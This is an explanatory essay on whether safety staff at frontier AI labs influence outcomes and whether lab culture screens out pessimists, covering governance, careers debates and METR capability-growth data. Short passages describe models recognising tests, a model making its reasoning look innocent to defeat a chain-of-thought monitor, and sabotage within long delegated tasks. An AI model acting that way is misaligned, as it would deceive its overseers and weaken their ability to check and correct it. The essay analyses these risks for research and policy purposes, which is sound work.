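# Can AI safety researchers inside frontier labs change outcomes, and does company culture filter out pessimists?

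## What safety staff do at frontier labs and what is in dispute

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, and Meta and xAI also train large general-purpose models. These labs employ safety staff, whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the risks of the company's own models. The risks include a model helping someone make a biological weapon and a model pursuing aims nobody gave it. Some people who study these risks think the worst case is human extinction.

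Critics say that safety work inside the labs changes too little and comes too late, and that company culture selects against pessimists. In their view, hiring, promotion and departures gradually leave a lab with fewer of the most worried people, so it hears less alarm from its own staff than it should. Both complaints are hard to test because outsiders rarely see how a lab makes release decisions or whom it turns away.

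### The work

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Alignment researchers devise training methods, pass them to the teams that train the models, and then check whether the methods worked. The results appear in documents such as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). In the August edition, staff argue that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. They also list ways the argument could fail. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the testers believe, which would make good behaviour under test weaker evidence than it looks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic publishes these reports, sometimes with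 redactions, and shares the unredacted text with employees who hold its regular clearance.

Interpretability researchers study the same problem by examining the model's internals. Nobody writes a neural network's rules by hand, so they try to work out which patterns of internal activity correspond to which concepts or plans. They write papers that are read as much outside the company as inside it, and they build tools that alignment researchers can use to check whether a model's stated reasoning matches what it is computing.

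Staff who test for dangerous capabilities try to find out what a model could do, whatever its intentions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers four areas: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The harms it considers include any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Before a release, staff run tests with score levels set in advance. A low score can help rule out a capability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it, so staff then look for more evidence, such as human experts probing the model or costly evaluations by third parties. Better tools may later draw more out of the same model, so OpenAI treats a one-time result as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has also treated models as over a threshold simply because it could not rule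 that out.

The process ends in a rating, which goes to senior safety leaders and executives. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI gave its first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity to a model called Astra. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security holes and develop attacks that exploit them, even in many well-defended systems, without a human directing each step.

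A rating like that creates work for the safeguards teams, which build classifiers (models that scan requests and answers for dangerous content), access controls and monitoring systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sealed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once the company deploys a model internally, and protection against misuse after public release. The teams deliver working software to the engineers who run the company's services. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A safeguards team can design such a monitor, but someone with authority over the budget has to approve the spending.

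Safety policy staff draft the lab's safety framework, a published policy that sets out which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. They also help assemble risk reports. Executives and directors read these documents, and regulators increasingly do too. OpenAI, for example, wrote its governance framework to meet requirements including those of California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice.

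No reliable count exists of how many people did safety work at frontier labs in 2025 or 2026. The figure in circulation comes from Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, which calls it "a rough estimate". According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, roughly 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full-time on safety, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The count has no stated definition of safety work, so it is unclear whether it includes an engineer who tunes a weapons classifier or a researcher who spends half the week on alignment. It supports little more than the conclusion that safety staff number in the hundreds and are a small minority of employees. The labs have not published a reliable count themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements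 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power, but not how many people work on safety.

### Who decides

Most safety staff work in an advisory role. A lab's executives decide whether to train, delay or release a model, and a board oversees the executives.

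Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The group can recommend release, or ask for more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision to approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees that decision. A tester's finding therefore passes through at least two layers, the advisory group and the company's leadership, before it binds anyone.

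Anthropic divides the work differently. Williams and Freund describe a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees compliance with the company's safety policy, an anonymous channel through which staff can report violations, and a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, must approve a risk report only when the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what rival models already pose. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could also have promised to get board approval before deploying any model above a set capability level. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, had no such rule. In April, Anthropic (2026) gave the Trust the power to request outside review of risk reports. It also made explicit that the company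 remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, though this does not give an alignment team the right to order a pause.

The formal checks also come mostly late in a model's development. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and sets requirements during development only for those at the "Critical" level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September 2026, argued that the company should also produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still developing the framework for this documentation and described the most rigorous version as an aspiration.

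In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to a machine-written summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Constantin reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework that month.

Some safety staff hold senior positions. Anca Dragan, a Google vice-president for AI safety and alignment, and Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and leads its interpretability research, are among the lab employees who signed the open statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Nearly all other safety staff influence releases through persuasion, by presenting a test result or memo that an executive may decide not to act on.

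### Too little, too late

The best-known version of the first complaint came from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, not on the safety staff but in pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires much of its basic ability. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake. That charge was narrower than many headlines suggested. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and wrote that the company has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, as Fortune (2026) reported. The dispute is therefore over whether real safety work is enough. It could be "too little" if its effect is too small, or "too late" if the models that most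 need better methods arrive before those methods are ready, since methods that work on this year's models would then be of limited use.

Answering either half of the question requires a standard for meaningful change. The sensible standard is whether a decision, a safeguard or the pace of development differs from what it would have been without the person or team. Papers and headcount do not meet this standard on their own, but a paper does if a lab trains or monitors a model differently because of it.

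Astra shows how hard it is to tell how much safety staff changed an outcome. OpenAI's staff rated the model Critical, the rating called for stronger safeguards, and the company had released it by mid-September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). No one can observe what would have happened without the testers. If OpenAI would otherwise have released Astra with weaker safeguards, they made a meaningful difference, even though they did not stop the release. If regulators or large customers would have forced the same safeguards anyway, the testers' contribution was much smaller.

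Employees' influence is harder to judge when several pressures push the same way. During 2026, OpenAI came to support a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. Researchers and other employees said in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) that they had helped bring about the shift. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed it to what the company was seeing in its own technology. People close to the labs said executives had adapted in response to political backlash and safety incidents. All of these accounts could be true, and the employees' influence could have been almost anywhere from trivial to decisive.

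Safety research can also increase overall risk. A model that follows instructions reliably is safer and easier to sell, and the extra revenue can pay for faster development. A fair assessment has to weigh that against any safety benefit from the same research.

### Four beliefs that go by the name of pessimism

The claim that company culture filters out pessimists describes a selection effect, a difference between a group and the wider population caused by who joins and who leaves. This can happen without a rule against pessimists or any intent to exclude them. Naming a few worried employees doesn't refute the claim, because a lab can employ dozens of pessimists and still have a much smaller share of them than the pool of qualified researchers.

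A worse difficulty is that "pessimist" covers at least four beliefs, which answer different questions.

1. Catastrophe is fairly likely. This is a forecast about the world. Hubinger's personal estimate, a chance above 10% of human extinction within a decade, would count for most people, though no agreed cut-off exists.
2. Alignment will not be solved in time. This is a forecast about research. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, came near it in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, worrying that efforts to reduce the risks "may fail to keep up with the pace of development". "May fail" is still some way short of "will fail".
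3. This company makes matters worse. This is a judgement on an employer, and a counterfactual one, since it compares the world with a world in which the company did something else or did not exist. Coxon came close to it in writing of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly".
4. Development should stop. This is a position on policy, and a stronger one than wanting a slowdown or wanting the means to arrange one.

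People often overlook the last distinction. The 1,171 employees who signed the statement in July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, so a signature is weak evidence that an employee is a dissident.

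A person can consistently hold the first two beliefs and reject the last two. A researcher might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and doubt that alignment methods will be ready, but also think that a rival lab would take fewer precautions and that one company stopping alone would only give that rival the lead. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic defends its 2026 policy with a similar argument, that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down while others did not. On those premises, joining the lab is a reasonable response to being frightened. Conversely, someone who puts the risk at 2% may want development to stop because they believe nobody has the right to take that chance with everyone's life.

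Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote under the July statement that the world is in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", and that survival depends on coordinating to slow it down. Paul Christiano, a long-established alignment researcher, warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he did so while announcing a move to OpenAI's nonprofit safety team. Neither remark shows what its author thinks of OpenAI's own net effect.

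Labs therefore do have room for people who expect disaster. But they might keep many people who fear the technology while losing those who think the company itself does harm or who want the work to end. A survey of employees' extinction estimates could completely miss the absence of these people, who would be the most likely to argue against training the next model.

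## How one researcher's presence could make a difference

Suppose a frontier lab hires an alignment researcher who finds a better way to detect when a model is hiding what it is doing. The hire makes the world safer only if the method works, the lab uses it, using it lowers the risk of something serious, and the person the lab would otherwise have hired would not have done the same.

The job can also do harm. The researcher may help the lab build stronger models sooner, or make it look more careful than it is. A rough formula combines the benefit and the harm:

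net effect = *a* × (*e1* − *e2*) − *h*

Here *a* is the chance that the lab adopts the work, *e1* is how much the adopted work would reduce the risk of catastrophe, *e2* is how much the likely replacement's work would have reduced it, and *h* is the extra harm from speeding up the lab or lending it credibility.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the following numbers are purely illustrative. Let *a* be 0.3, *e1* 0.010 percentage points, *e2* 0.006 and *h* 0.001. Then:

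0.3 × (0.010 − 0.006) − 0.001 = 0.0012 − 0.001 = +0.0002 percentage points

The hire would lower the risk by two chances in a million. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that reduction would save about 16,000 lives in expectation, which is why people who take the risk seriously argue over such small numbers.

The result is fragile because the benefit and the harm are each at least five times as large as the gap between them. It turns negative if *a* falls below 0.25, if *h* rises above 0.0012, or if the replacement is slightly better than expected and *e2* passes about 0.0067. Two people who agree on almost every estimate could therefore give a job applicant opposite advice.

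The formula assumes that the lab would be equally likely to adopt the replacement's work, but a persuasive engineer with an ordinary method may do more good than a brilliant one whose work nobody uses. The formula also leaves out what the researcher would have done after turning the job down, which could matter more than any factor it includes.

### What an insider can get done

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024), a review by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, makes the fullest case for joining. Safety staff inside a lab may have stronger models than outsiders can use, more computing power, better experimental tools, more information and stronger collaborators. People who write safety procedures can talk to the engineers who must follow them. 80,000 Hours therefore considers some safety roles probably among the highest-impact jobs anywhere,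 even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. The review draws on three surveys of people the nonprofit regards as experts, so it is informed opinion rather than measurement. The nonprofit discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

Access to better models and more computing power improves the research, which raises *e1*. Being close to the engineers raises *a*. An outside researcher needs somebody at the lab to read the paper, believe it and change a system because of it, whereas an employee has a manager whose job includes arguing for the team's work.

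Even so, getting a change adopted is hard. Rohin Shah, who leads safety and alignment work on artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that his team has plenty of ideas and struggles mainly to implement them. DeepMind's main model, Gemini, is a single set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, such as running fast and handling many languages. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly interfere with several of the others, so the company can make only a few such changes at a time. Filters outside the model are much easier to change. Shah advises people who want a lab to do something to assume it is apathetic rather than hostile, specify the exact change, and show that it won't damage anything else.

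If Shah is right, *a* varies a great deal between proposals. It would be fairly high for a cheap filter, lower for a new training method and lowest for anything that costs the company serious money. Joe Carlsmith, writing shortly before joining Anthropic, is wary in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) of any plan that relies on the company doing the right thing at significant commercial cost. Because a lab can make only so many changes, adopting one may also push out another, in which case the net benefit is only the difference between their benefits.

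Shah called company safety teams "probably the biggest force" in making AI systems safer at a technical level. Shah runs such a team, so this claim should be discounted somewhat, and the outside research that Shah found most useful suggests that outsiders can also supply important ideas that labs adopt. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, developed much of the work on AI control, which tries to stop a model from doing damage even if it has bad aims. This work distinguishes models that developers can trust from those they can't, and tests how well different monitoring schemes work. Shah expects DeepMind's case for Gemini's safety to rest largely on AI control in the medium term.

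Critics of lab work sometimes go further and say that a lab's ordinary engineers could adopt published safety methods without any safety colleagues. If so, the lab would get most of *e1* in the formula without the hire. Shah's account of Gemini makes this hard to believe for methods that change the model itself, because someone has to want the change enough to get it past all the other requirements.

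### Ten people at a careless lab

All this assumes a lab with some interest in safety. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) considered a worse case, in which a rushed company only claims to care about AI risk but employs ten people who are very worried about misaligned models. The ten have little influence in the company, and they keep their jobs by making it easier to let them work than to fire them. Shlegeris, who works on AI control at Redwood, imagined them with about 3% of the company's computing power and the freedom to install safety measures that don't slow anyone else down. Shlegeris concluded that "ten is much better than zero", especially if many more people outside the company do research that the ten can use.

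Several people who replied thought this was too generous. Shah's main objection was that almost every useful safety measure affects other people's work. Shah thought ten researchers picked at random would probably achieve little, though a well-chosen ten might do something. Shah also estimated that they would get about 0.3% of the company's computing power, a tenth of Shlegeris's figure, because a company gives less to work it values less.

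Shah thought useful safety work was possible even with 0.3% of the computing power, so the tenfold gap matters less than whether ten people without allies can change how their colleagues work, which is a question about *a*. The two sides were close on one example. Shah accepted that the ten could probably check the company's internal use of its models after the fact, because that would inconvenience few people. But ten people could not make a reluctant company pay for more ambitious monitoring, such as OpenAI's costly new system.

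A commenter on Shlegeris's essay noted that the argument does not carry over to Anthropic, where many people would already try to put reasonable safety techniques in place, so one more adds much less. Going by Olson's rough headcounts, a fourth safety employee at xAI would then do more than a 201st at OpenAI, if the two companies were equally willing to listen. But a lab with hardly any safety staff probably doesn't value them much, so *a* may be lowest where an extra person has the most left to do.

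### "Someone else would take the job"

Labs have far more applicants than openings, and both sides of the debate use this fact. Someone considering a safety role may argue that the person hired instead would care less about catastrophe and do worse work, so *e2* is well below *e1*. Someone considering a job building stronger models may argue that the person hired instead would do the same damage, so *h* is close to zero.

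80,000 Hours thinks the second use is weak. An offer is imperfect evidence that a candidate would do the job better than the runner-up, and doing a harmful job better causes more harm. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the labs are short of talent, in which case an extra candidate adds to the total work done instead of displacing someone.

The same reasoning strengthens the case for taking a safety job if the lab would otherwise have left the post empty. *e2* is then zero, and the illustrative net effect rises from 0.0002 to 0.002 percentage points. But an empty post also does no harm, so *h* must include everything the job does to speed up the lab or improve its image, not just the harm beyond what a replacement would have done.

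Some people apply the argument to capabilities jobs. They expect to do no extra harm, because someone else would have built the model anyway, and to add some safety, because they are more worried about the risks than that person would be. This is true only if the candidate is no better than the runner-up at building models but clearly better at making them safer. Such people may exist, but the high pay gives candidates a motive to believe they are among them.

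A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argued for taking capabilities jobs anyway. The commenter's first point was that colleagues can easily dismiss a safety researcher who warns about extinction, since worrying is that person's whole job, but find it harder to dismiss an engineer who builds the models. The second was that the engineer may see work that the company keeps from safety staff. Coxon, whose resignation drew so much attention, worked in pretraining, which fits the first point, though one case can't show that the job title was the reason for the attention.

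80,000 Hours advises its readers to avoid capabilities and business roles unless they trust the company's leadership enough to want the company to succeed. This more cautious rule is the better one on balance, because the daily work in these jobs does the harm, while the benefit depends on being persuasive in spare moments.

### Influence, seniority and conformity

Critics of lab work direct much of their fire at *a*. Their argument has three premises.

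1. Influence needs seniority. A few senior people decide whether to train the next model and when to release it.
2. Seniority needs conformity. To rise, an employee has to do well in an organisation whose income depends on stronger models. People who keep objecting either stop rising or gradually come round to the company's view.
3. A new hire has little leverage. Newcomers have neither rank nor much goodwill, and every objection uses some of it up.

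It follows that no one with enough influence to steer a lab still wants to. An exception would have to reach a position of influence, keep their own judgement on the way, push the company to act against its financial interest and then survive the backlash. If each step had an even chance and the steps were independent, one person in sixteen would manage all four. The steps are not independent, because someone tough enough to keep their judgement is more likely to survive a backlash. The true odds are therefore probably better than multiplying suggests, though the critics' argument only requires them to be poor.

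The first premise is right about training and release but much less convincing about safeguards. Shah told Wiblin that the DeepMind team increasingly needs people who will take an obviously useful measure and get it into the product, which calls for more software engineering and less original research. That work doesn't require a senior position. The ten people Shlegeris describes aren't senior either, and they can act freely because nobody else cares enough to stop them.

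Critics reply that labs adopt small safeguards because these don't threaten the business, and that no lab has a workable method for aligning systems much smarter than people. On this view, a better filter on this year's model would do nothing about the danger that matters most. That reply moves the dispute from *a* to *e1*. Shah thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible but sees no compelling argument that it will happen by default, and expects researchers to be able to work on many of the underlying problems step by step. Someone who agrees will give practical work inside a lab a respectable *e1*, while someone who thinks the problem needs breakthroughs that no lab is near will put *e1* close to zero, and no amount of access or influence can make up for that.

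The second premise has some support from people who still recommend lab jobs. 80,000 Hours warns that colleagues may change a newcomer's mind for bad reasons, that high pay makes it hard to leave, and that the people describing a lab's good intentions are "selected for their belief in the company's decisions". It also advises safety-minded employees to spend almost all their working time doing their jobs well, because criticism carries more weight from a high performer. In giving this sensible advice, 80,000 Hours concedes much of the premise, since an employee who follows it will look much like everyone else most of the time.

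Hubinger and Carlsmith are counterexamples to a strict rule that only conformists can hold good positions. Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic and publicly backed Coxon. Carlsmith joined the company after writing that the technology it is developing has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, that no developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race. Before starting, Carlsmith agreed that Anthropic must approve public writing about Carlsmith's work there, but not personal writing on AI in general. Few new hires could get such terms, and Carlsmith arrived with years of published work on AI risk. These two cases are weak evidence of how a junior researcher without a reputation would fare.

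Even advocates of working at frontier labs now put less weight on the chance to influence them. In 2023, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* listed the chance to shape the lab's approach to governance among the main advantages. The revised review says that wanting to influence a lab's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there, though it can be a bonus. Between the two versions, several senior safety staff left OpenAI, complaining of a lack of support. The case for joining now rests mainly on the technical work.

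A safety researcher can also influence colleagues informally, without holding a senior position. Derek Shiller, replying to a critic of lab jobs on the Effective Altruism Forum, bet that capabilities researchers would take the risks more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who was worried. This would add to *e1* without any formal decision to adopt anything. It is plausible, since people pick up beliefs from colleagues. But the worried researcher could also pick up beliefs from the capabilities researchers, and labs have many more people who build models than people who worry about them.

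### Lending the lab credibility

Shiller was answering Remmelt Ellen (2024), who argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that safety staff do damage rather than just achieve little. Each of Ellen's four reasons concerns a particular part of the formula.

| Ellen's reason | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Safety methods can't catch up with models that grow so fast and connect to so much | Lowers *e1* |
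| Managers under competitive pressure can move safety staff to other work | Lowers *a* and *e1* |
| Safety research can improve products or give colleagues ideas for new capabilities | Raises *h* |
| Visible safety work helps labs recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers | Raises *h* |

In the comments, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the first two reasons make the jobs less attractive but can't make them harmful. In the formula, as long as the hire is at least as good as the replacement, shrinking *a* or *e1* only moves the benefit towards zero, so Ellen needs *h* to get a negative number.

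The last reason is the most important to the argument, and Ellen explained it by distinguishing actual safety from perceived safety. A lab depends on investors, customers, recruits and regulators, who judge it mostly by what they hear. They could restrict the lab if they thought its systems were dangerous, and Ellen believes only restriction would work. A respected safety team makes them less likely to restrict it. So even honest, competent research can improve the lab's image more than it improves safety, and prevent the restrictions that would work better. Cotton-Barratt summarized the argument in roughly these terms, and Ellen accepted the summary.

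The evidence for this is thin. Ellen cites the tobacco, drug and oil industries, which hid the harm their products did, but these comparisons can't show how much a lab gains from one more alignment researcher. The post also claims that Google had made DeepMind safety researchers spend time on Gemini, though Ellen said this was third-hand. The evidence for the general mechanism is slightly better. Carlsmith, who is not hostile to Anthropic, thinks it plausible that the company gained credibility with investors and safety-minded people by seeming reluctant to push the frontier.

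Cotton-Barratt replied that control methods, or alignment techniques that only work for a while, might keep systems safe long enough for AI to help with the harder research, which would raise *e1*. Cotton-Barratt also replied that the work could raise or lower perceived safety, since staff who monitor dangerous capabilities may find results that alarm outsiders. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra, two and a half years later, was such a result, although Ellen had already objected that this monitoring also advertises how powerful the models are.

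The most damaging reply came from Cotton-Barratt, who doubted that investors or regulators could tell a strong safety team from a mediocre one. If they can't, the lab gets its credibility from having a team at all, and a talented researcher who joins adds almost nothing to *h* but does add to *e1*. Ellen called this a fair argument and promised to think about it.

Ellen had argued elsewhere that looking at one person's choice is too narrow. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending lab jobs, she said, a whole community would learn that it should no longer support these companies. She would rather see less talented people take the jobs without that endorsement. The formula misses this effect because it takes everyone else's behaviour as given. One refusal may not hurt a lab, while a few hundred may ruin its reputation. But a few hundred refusals would also take away the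 people who build and test the safeguards. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the lost credibility leading to real restrictions, which Ellen hopes for but gives little evidence to expect.

For a single applicant, then, the credibility argument is weaker than Ellen makes it, and the chance of adoption and the quality of whoever would be hired instead probably matter more. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes the effect of the company from the effect of a particular job. To a first approximation, Carlsmith argues, employees should expect to strengthen whatever their institution is already doing, but some work can do enough in the opposite direction to outweigh that. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, and also knows people whose safety work seems worthwhile at institutions much more likely to be harmful.

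Ellen said it would count against the argument if safety researchers persuaded their colleagues of the need to stop scaling dangerous systems. In February 2024 Ellen had not seen that happen. The lab employees' statement of July 2026 only partly meets that test, because it did not ask for a halt.

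## Whether safety research can keep up with capabilities

Rohin Shah expects researchers to be able to work on many alignment problems step by step, which assumes they have enough time for each step. Critics of lab safety work doubt they do, arguing that capabilities grow quickly while a safety method takes months or years to invent, test and build into a product. A method built for one generation of models may also fail on the next, so a team that finishes late may have solved a problem that newer models no longer have.

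Most of the argument depends on that last point, because slow research would still add up if the methods kept working. For example, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of deception works as long as the model writes out its real reasoning in words people can follow. A later model might reason in a less readable form, or training might teach it to produce reasoning that looks innocent. The team would then have to start again with a more capable model.

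*Pacing the Frontier*, from lab employees, raises a similar worry about the whole field, warning that once AI automates AI research, capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

### How fast capabilities are growing

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, maintains the best-known measure of their progress. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage rather than how long the model runs, so a model with a 10-hour horizon may finish a 10-hour task in minutes.

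METR's original data, from March 2025, showed that the length of tasks the best models could manage had doubled about every seven months from 2019 onwards. METR (2026) got the same figure in January after re-estimating the newer models on a revised set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models could manage tasks of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

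If a safety project takes *m* months and the horizon doubles every *d* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) during the project.

| Length of project | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |
| 18 months | 5.9-fold | 32-fold |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 102-fold |

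If a team began a 12-month project when the best public models had a 27-hour horizon, the horizon would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by the time the team finished. After 18 months it would be about 860 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work. Jack Lindsey, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote that the team turned in December 2026 towards safety work that can produce useful results within 18 months. The team could be planning for a period in which the horizon grows 32-fold.

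METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in either direction would put growth over 12 months between about 8-fold and 13-fold. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, which could also bias the doubling time.

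### The speed-up at Anthropic

Time horizons come from models across the industry, while METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a single company from the inside. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

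The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into a single scale. METR estimated that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check much of it.

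The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began training models to reason at length before answering. Anthropic showed no such jump until late 2025. Its speed-up might therefore be the same one-off gain arriving later, with little help from AI coding agents. METR accepted that factors other than AI probably influenced the start of the acceleration, but its reasons for crediting AI with the current pace are redacted.

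The cause of the speed-up matters to safety staff mainly because it affects the future pace of progress. After a one-off gain, progress would be faster but steady. If AI is now speeding up its own development, the time available for each project could keep shrinking. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that runaway progress will follow. Davidson argued that a shortage of computing power for experiments hasn't stopped the speed-up so far but could still do so later.

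Specialists did not expect so large a speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A safety team that planned its year around such a forecast would have had much less time than it expected.

### How much of the research AI now leads

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how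 automated each kind was on a six-level scale.

"Led" means the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises. None of the tasks reached the top level, where Claude works with no human involvement. More than 90% of the work was at or above the level where a person and the AI collaborate.

Claude graded its own work here, so the 26% is inflated if Claude consistently overrates itself. The same bias would probably have inflated February's figure, so the rise is more convincing than the level. The estimate also treats the work as a collection of tasks, and the few that Claude doesn't lead may limit how fast the rest can go. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers spoke of "signs of life". METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and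 thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's trend from only six months of data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

### Why a longer horizon is not the same as more risk

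The horizon measures whether a model can finish a task, but risk also depends on whether the model would attempt something harmful, whether people would ask it to, what systems it can reach and which safeguards are in place. A tenfold longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean ten times the danger, since some dangerous requests need only a short answer and many month-long software projects are harmless.

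In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. They assessed capability separately, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

A task's difficulty for AI does not rise in proportion to the time it takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI developers than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Today's doublings in the length of tasks AI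 can complete are therefore more even steps in difficulty than some of the early ones were, and the flat stretch below 30 minutes gives little reason to discount them.

Data from real work give a bigger reason for caution. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. If Naam is right, safety teams have more time than the doubling arithmetic suggests, but they also get less help from AI with their own work.

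A longer horizon raises the risk in one direct way, because a person who hands a week's work to an AI sees fewer of the intermediate steps than someone who hands over an hour's. A mistake or deliberate sabotage can then do damage for longer before anyone checks.

### Using AI to speed up safety research

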